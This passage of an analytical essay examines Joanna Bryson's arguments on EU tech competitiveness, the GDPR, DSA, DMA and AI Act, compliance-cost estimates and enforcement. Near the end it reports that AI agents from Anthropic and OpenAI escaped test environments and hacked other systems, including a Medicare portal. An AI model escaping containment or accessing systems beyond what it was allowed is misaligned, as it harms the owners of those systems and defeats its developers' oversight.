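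Market value is a poor measure of AI strength because it covers everything a company does. The data include Visa, Toyota and the oil company Saudi Aramco, which was worth around €1.6 trillion in September 2020, half the total for the rest of the world. Without Aramco, the rest of the world would fall behind China and the EEA combined (€1.6 trillion against €1.9 trillion), which reverses one of the article's findings. Market value does measure a company's ability to raise money, buy rivals and put pressure on governments, so it is a better guide to corporate power, Bryson's main concern, than to technical skill.

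The study also credits subsidiaries' patents to the parent company's country. DeepMind is a London laboratory, but its patents count as American because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns it. That is reasonable for a study of who controls AI, but it hides where some of the inventing happens.

### The follow-up study

In a 2023 slide, Bryson asked, "Is every year like 2020?" Wiebke Dorfs, one of her 2022 master's students (Bryson, 2025), addressed this question in her dissertation. Dorfs examined 2018, 2019 and 2021, and lowered the threshold to one patent. In her slides, Bryson put the heading "Value or Bubble?" beside the 2021 results.

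In her 2025 chapter, Bryson says that newer data show the EU doing even better against China and give some indication that the US lead in market value is partly a bubble. She cites a paper with Dorfs that was still in preparation and was not among the governance publications on her website in March 2026, so readers cannot yet check the result. The lower threshold should treat small firms more fairly, but it also means that any change from the 2021 article could come from the new threshold rather than the newer data.

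### The position in 2026

The strongest public AI models now come from the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. This looks more like a two-country race than the 2021 data did, and Europe's place in it is worse. The study's method would also have missed OpenAI, which had no share price in 2020 and rarely patented anything, and Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

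The evidence on computing power gives more support to Bryson and Malikova's view that people had exaggerated China's capacity. US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its US rival Nvidia. However, according to a Bruegel policy brief, China appears to be succeeding in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, with some caveats.

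Europe still matters in parts of the industry that a ranking of models leaves out. The Dutch company ASML, which is in the 2021 data, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The essays in the Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) also show continuing disagreement over whether the contest should be called a race.

### Does regulation explain Europe's lack of technology giants?

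Europe could be behind for reasons that have little to do with its digital laws. Stagnaro and Năsulea (2025) argue against those laws in *Digital Revival?*, a volume they edited for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks. They argue that the EU responded to its weakness in innovation by trying to become a regulatory power, and that this made the weakness worse.

The contributors mainly complain that the GDPR favours big companies. Every firm has to map its data, keep records and train staff, but a large one can spread the cost over far more customers. AI developers also need large and varied datasets, but the GDPR limits how much personal data a company may collect and whether it may reuse that data for another purpose. The editors add that several large platforms have kept new services out of Europe, and that this hurts businesses and households there.

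The volume's most striking figures, however, are about finance. In its first chapter, the economist Cécile Philippe reports that European companies had a market value equal to 70% of the EU's GDP at the end of 2020, compared with an average of 147% across the OECD. A year later, pension funds held assets worth 34% of GDP in the EU and 100% in the OECD. Risky young companies need investors who can wait years for a return, and banks are badly suited to this. Philippe wants Europe to prioritize these financing problems, which is slightly at odds with the volume's subtitle, *How regulation prevents the rise of European tech leaders*.

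Thin stock markets also partly explain Europe's low market value in the 2021 study. If European companies were valued at the OECD average, the EEA's €0.40 trillion would roughly double to €0.83 trillion, still less than three-fifths of China's total.

The GDPR can't explain why Europe had no equivalents of Google, Amazon and Facebook by 2018, because those companies were already giants when the law began to apply that year. The law may have made catching up harder, though. Critics could also blame older rules, since Bryson herself says that Europe had fairly good data protection laws from the 1980s onwards.

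Bryson replies that the GDPR was meant to make the European market bigger by replacing the separate laws of 28 countries with one. If, for example, complying with each national law cost €10,000 and complying with the GDPR cost €50,000, a company that sells in all 28 countries would save €230,000. A company that sells only at home would pay €40,000 more, and would gain only if the single market later helped it expand. Bryson and her critics could therefore both be right, but about different companies.

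Her evidence for the size of the benefit is thin. She says a student's research, which has not been peer reviewed, suggests that harmonisation was worth far more than the cost of compliance, even for small and medium-sized firms. The result surprised the student, who had set out to study the costs. Companies in other sectors have also told Bryson that complying with the GDPR costs them very little compared with their own industry's rules. That is less reassuring for start-ups with no compliance staff, which she thinks governments should help. The cost of complying with the AI Act is a separate question. A better test of the GDPR's benefit would compare firms that sell across borders with similar firms that don't, before and after 2018.

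The EPICENTER volume also questions whether Europe has one set of rules in practice. Germany has a data protection authority in each of its sixteen states, and Poland's highest administrative court decided, unlike courts elsewhere, that vehicle number plates are not personal data. But the volume proposes giving the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, more power to make binding decisions. On this point, the critics want more of the harmonisation that Bryson says the GDPR provides.

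Bryson's deeper disagreement with the race argument is about where power comes from. In an interview, Gulan's *Your Strength Is Your Aggregate GDP × Your Motivation to Stay Unified*, she measures a bloc's strength by the size of its economy and its willingness to act together, not by how many giant companies it has. This explains how Europe could impose the GDPR on American firms, but not what Europe should do if a supplier it depends on withdraws. Bryson raises that danger in the same interview, saying everyone should be terrified that a government might be able to switch off their devices. This worry is probably the best reason for Europe to want more technology companies of its own, but it is no reason to regulate the American ones less.

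EU policy has already moved some way towards the critics' position. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a shift from regulation towards innovation, and warns that deregulation, though it may bring some gains, poses serious risks to democratic oversight.

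## The EU's Digital Services Act, Digital Markets Act and AI Act

Bryson considers the AI Act the least important of the EU's recent digital laws. In her chapter for Raue and colleagues, she calls it "beautifully boring" and writes that the DSA and the DMA did more about the companies that worried her. She had loved Google as a tool but wondered who constrained its power. Twitter worried her despite its fairly small market value, because by 2016 the leaders of about 90% of UN member countries were using it.

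She has also suggested that the AI Act was a decoy that kept American companies busy while the EU passed the DSA and the DMA, which would affect them more. She introduces this speculation with "I sometimes think" and offers no evidence for it. The dates also make a deliberate plan less likely. *Reflections on the EU’s AI Act and How we Could Make it* (Haataja and Bryson, 2022) traces the Act back to a European Parliament resolution of 2017, three years before the Commission proposed the DSA and the DMA. The leaked Google document that Bryson and Malikova cite dates from 2020, so Google was already planning its lobbying before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Act may still have absorbed some attention in 2021 and early 2022, when legislators were negotiating all three laws.

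### The DSA: companies do the work and the regulator checks it

The DSA places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each must assess every year how its service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children, and then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. It must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. It must also explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. It must keep a public archive of advertisements that shows who paid for each one and whom it targeted. Approved researchers can ask for internal data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

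Bryson's case for the DSA starts from the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election. Different people saw different advertisements online, and nobody recorded and disclosed them, although UK election law, at least, required it. The DSA's advertising archive lets outsiders check whether companies and campaigns obey existing laws. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation* she adds that the EU could never play "cops and robbers" with every part of an AI business. The company therefore has to examine its own risks, and the regulator can "check the work" both before and after something goes wrong.

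This saves the regulator a lot of work, but the company describes its own risks and chooses its own auditor. Researchers with access to the data provide a check that the company does not pay for, so a company that refuses them access undermines much of the scheme.

The DSA also suits Bryson's worry about Twitter because its threshold is based on the number of users rather than on money. In October 2024 the Commission decided that X (formerly Twitter) was not a gatekeeper under the DMA, so its political influence is a matter for the DSA.

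### The DMA and Bryson's change of mind

According to its full title, the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) concerns "contestable and fair markets in the digital sector". It covers services such as search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two tests:

- The company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states.
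- The service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

A company can contest the presumption. Stibbe's *Digital Markets Act*, a law firm's guide to the original proposal, notes that the Commission can also designate a company that misses some of the thresholds. The final law kept this power, and in November 2025 the Commission began to examine whether to use it on the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. By May 2024 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

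A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products, combine personal data from different services without consent, or use its business customers' private data to compete with them. It must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It must also tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, much as Tirole recommends.

Bryson at first doubted that Europe needed the DMA. It already had competition law and a department to enforce it, and she thought the EU's courts should support that department more. She also believes a lot of bad regulation comes from treating the digital sector as an exception. She changed her mind because the DMA lets the Commission negotiate with a company and adjust penalties as the company responds. People in Germany's justice ministry also told her they see the law as a testing ground for a new style of antitrust,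 which might later improve enforcement in other sectors.

Speed is another reason. The Commission opened its competition case over Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. In a competition case, the Commission has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and prove an abuse. The DMA bans self-preferencing in advance, so the Commission can skip most of these steps. Its first DMA investigations of Apple and Meta took thirteen months.

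However, ordinary competition law still leads to larger fines than the DMA or DSA. In September 2025 the Commission used it to fine Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology, more than three times that year's DMA and DSA fines combined. Bryson's original question is therefore still partly relevant.

Bryson writes that a company that behaves anticompetitively can face stronger sanctions, which may eventually include a break-up, and that enforcement can weaken for one that shows it is trustworthy. Only the first claim is right. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% if the company repeats a similar breach on the same service within eight years. After three breaches in eight years, the Commission can open an investigation into systematic non-compliance. If it finds that the company has also maintained or strengthened its position, it can impose any proportionate and necessary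 remedy, including a break-up.

No provision of the Digital Markets Act lightens a gatekeeper's duties as a reward for good behaviour. A company cannot negotiate over whether the rules apply to it, and its designation as a gatekeeper ends when the facts behind it change, for example because users leave. It can discuss its plans with the Commission, offer binding commitments during an investigation into systematic non-compliance, and get a daily penalty reduced once it complies. The Commission also drops cases, as it did in April 2025 after Apple made it easier to choose another browser on the iPhone.

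### The AI Act as product law

Bryson reads the AI Act as a statement that product law applies to software. Developers used to tell her that software couldn't be a product because they built it on libraries that kept changing. She holds software companies responsible for the components they use, just as car makers are responsible for parts from their suppliers. She thinks they should therefore use fixed versions of their libraries and make sure that a system that learns after release still performs as promised. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, now explicitly classes software as a product. Kaminski (2026) also analyses the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as a form of product safety law.

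The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to qualify. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design and data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Act adds no requirements for most other systems, although a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine.

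Bryson describes the AI Act too narrowly when she says it covers the part of the software industry where "actions happen without humans intervening". Skadden (2026) explains that classification under the Act's listed purposes depends on what a system is for, and that having a human in the loop does not exempt it. Software that helps judges find the relevant law and apply it to a case counts as high-risk, even though the judge makes the decision. A maker can exempt some systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people.

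The broader rule better fits the principle she argued for during the drafting, that the definition of AI should depend on a system's effects, not its technology. Someone who is refused a loan needs an explanation, she says, even if the lender made its decision with "clockwork and hamsters". A narrow technical definition would also have encouraged companies to choose obscure methods that fell outside it.

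Product law fits some of these harms better than others. An engineer can test whether a bridge carries its load. But a recruitment system may do what the employer wants and still treat applicants unfairly, so its maker has to decide what fairness means before testing for it.

In 2025 Bryson recalled that legislators had adopted almost everything she and Haataja recommended. They softened an early requirement for error-free data, which she had thought impossible to meet. But the final AI Act still lets each member state exempt public authorities from fines, which Haataja and Bryson had called unacceptable.

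### Small companies and large models

Bryson says the European Parliament tried to deal with rising compliance costs by limiting the AI Act to the few biggest companies, an approach she calls "terrifyingly wrong". Her example is Clearview AI, a small American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. The final Act bans companies of any size from the untargeted collection of facial images for such databases. Under the proposal Bryson describes, the ban would not have applied to Clearview.

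Clearview also shows that small companies can be harder to punish. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million under the GDPR, but it has no office in the EU and has largely ignored the fines. The threat of losing the European market works on Google, which earns a lot of money there, but hardly matters to a company with no European customers.

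Haataja and Bryson would have preferred a company's duties to grow with its effect on people. They asked what should happen when a start-up's system goes from affecting 4 million people to 40 million while its purpose stays the same. Bryson still regrets that the AI Act uses fixed risk levels instead of a continuum, though she accepts that companies seem to prefer the certainty.

She nevertheless approves of a size threshold for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Her reasoning is partly tongue-in-cheek. She suspects that the big companies wanted expensive rules to keep competitors out, and thinks they deserve the extra costs for forcing the subject into the Act in 2023. The threshold applies to the model, however, not the company. All makers of general-purpose models have some transparency duties, with partial exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that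 a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its maker must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

This is sensible while only a few rich companies can build the most dangerous models. As training becomes more efficient, a smaller company could build an equally capable model below the threshold, and Bryson's point about Clearview would apply again. The Commission can respond by designating individual models or changing the threshold.

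### What the AI Act costs

The argument over the AI Act's costs began in 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, published an estimate that Mueller summarised in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. That August, Haataja and Bryson replied in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the think tank had confused the Commission's own assessment with a study the Commission had commissioned. CEPS, the research institute that had led the study, made the same complaint a month later in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). Industry has kept producing high estimates, such as one in The Parliament Magazine's March 2026 opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

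| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, in Haataja and Bryson | First compliance for one high-risk system | €6,000–7,000 |
| Commission, in Haataja and Bryson | Outside assessment of that system, where required | €3,000–7,500 |
| CEPS | A new quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| Mueller | A smaller firm with one high-risk system | Up to €400,000 |
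| Haataja, as Bryson recalls it | One company | €80,000–200,000 |
| The Parliament Magazine | A firm with 50 workers | €320,000–600,000, then up to €150,000 a year |

Much of the disagreement is about which costs to count. A firm that already has a quality management system, meaning a set of procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, pays only for the additional work on each product, while a firm without one pays for the whole system. CEPS thinks the think tank reached €400,000 by adding the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance.

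Bryson remembers the think tank's figure as about two million euros per company per year, five times what it published for a smaller firm. The published figure and the top of Haataja's range differed by a factor of two.

A bigger problem with the €31 billion estimate is that it seems to apply CEPS's figure for high-risk systems to all spending on AI. CEPS had calculated that compliance could add as much as 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. If a tenth of systems are high-risk, as CEPS assumed, the total falls to about €3 billion. It falls further if companies already do some of the work.

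Tech Monitor reported that the Commission said companies have to ensure their systems are accurate anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller answered that in that case the law was unnecessary, and the Commission replied that it could not leave people's safety and rights to companies' good will. Mueller's objection also applies to Bryson, who says compliance should cost a well-run company next to nothing. But not every company is well run. The law should cost careless companies the most, although it also imposes costs on new firms that have not yet built their procedures.

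### Enforcement and American pressure

Bryson makes her praise conditional on enforcement, and she writes that whether the EU can enforce its digital laws is "an ongoing empirical experiment". She says weak enforcement has been a big problem with the GDPR, and she worries that the Commission has not searched widely enough for experts to staff its oversight bodies.

The Commission issued its first fines under the DMA in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying for its services and letting it combine their data for advertising. Each fine was about 0.14% or less of the company's worldwide turnover, and the maximum is 10%. That December, Meta agreed to offer a version with less personalised advertising, the sort of negotiated change Bryson hoped for.

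In the same month, the Commission issued the first DSA fine. It fined X €120 million because its blue ticks misled users about account verification, its advertising archive was inadequate and it obstructed researchers' access to data. The last two breaches concern the parts of the law that let outsiders check a company's work. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation of X, over sexualised images that people had made with its chatbot, Grok. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive because of features such as endless scrolling.

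The US government has tried to stop such cases. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. After the fine on X, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the US, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA. Both sides could lose from the dispute. The US had a $75 billion surplus in services trade with Europe in 2024, according to 2025 business testimony on the website of the House Energy and Commerce Democrats.

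Bryson expects a market of 450 million fairly wealthy people to give the EU the stronger bargaining position. She points out that Microsoft and Google threatened to withdraw services over the GDPR and then stayed. The decisions of 2025 suggest that American pressure did not stop enforcement. It may have kept the fines low, but regulators are often lenient with first offences under a new law, so the amounts alone can't show whether it did.

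### Delay, and the first big test of the AI Act

The AI Act has had more trouble within the EU. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for suspending the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in its Digital Omnibus package. According to the compliance firm Klarvo, the rules for listed uses would move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Skadden still described this as a proposal in June 2026. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems* (2026) noted that earlier transparency duties stayed on the original schedule.

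Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay, since companies are supposed to use them to show that they comply. Haataja and Bryson had warned in 2022 that missing standards were no excuse for poor documentation. That is fair for basic record-keeping, but harder on a small company that may have to redo its work when the standards arrive.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. According to The Next Web (August 2026), since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

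Such investigations would weaken the case for Bryson's ranking. Neither company was among the seven gatekeepers, and the conduct in question has little to do with recommendations or advertising. The Commission would be using the AI Act against two of the most important AI companies, under the part of the law that she thinks lobbying forced into it.

The AI Act may not apply, however. The Next Web (October 2026) reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this testing. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could say that they were testing in closed environments and that the agents escaped. The Commission could answer that an agent inside somebody else's computer is in the real world. If the companies are right, the Act will not have covered some of the most serious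 conduct so far, and "minor" will be a reasonable description of the Act. The Grok case also supports her ranking, because the Commission used the DSA to deal with a chatbot.

### Several regions instead of one world regime

Bryson predicts that the world will "probably wind up with eight to twelve" regulatory regions. Her reasons show that she would welcome this, and she does not want the whole world to adopt the EU's rules or anyone else's. Regions differ in their threats, cultures and ability to enforce rules, and a single world regulator would be a single target for capture. Even before Trump's second term, she suspected that American efforts to move AI governance to the global level were meant to reduce the power of the EU and others to make their own laws. Besides the EU and China, she mentions Brazil, Australia, India and the African Union as places building the capacity to protect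 their residents.

Bryson does not want 193 sets of rules either, because a market must be big enough to justify the cost of complying. If each set cost a company €200,000, the top of Haataja's range, and no work carried over between them, twelve sets would cost €2.4 million and 193 would cost €38.6 million. A company may choose to leave a small market with demanding rules. In Canada, which has about 40 million people, Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram since 2023 rather than pay publishers under a Canadian law. Australia has fewer people, so it might have to coordinate its rules with other countries to count as one of her regions.

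Regional rules work best when a company needs customers in the region where it does harm. The Medicare breach was different because OpenAI was not selling anything to Services Australia when its agent broke into the portal. Australia can penalise OpenAI afterwards, since the company has other customers there, but it would need American help to inspect a test conducted in the United States before anything went wrong. Bryson acknowledges that governing the infrastructure behind large platforms across borders is an enormous legal and diplomatic challenge. Eight to twelve regions would still need an agreement about what risks a company in one region may expose the others to.
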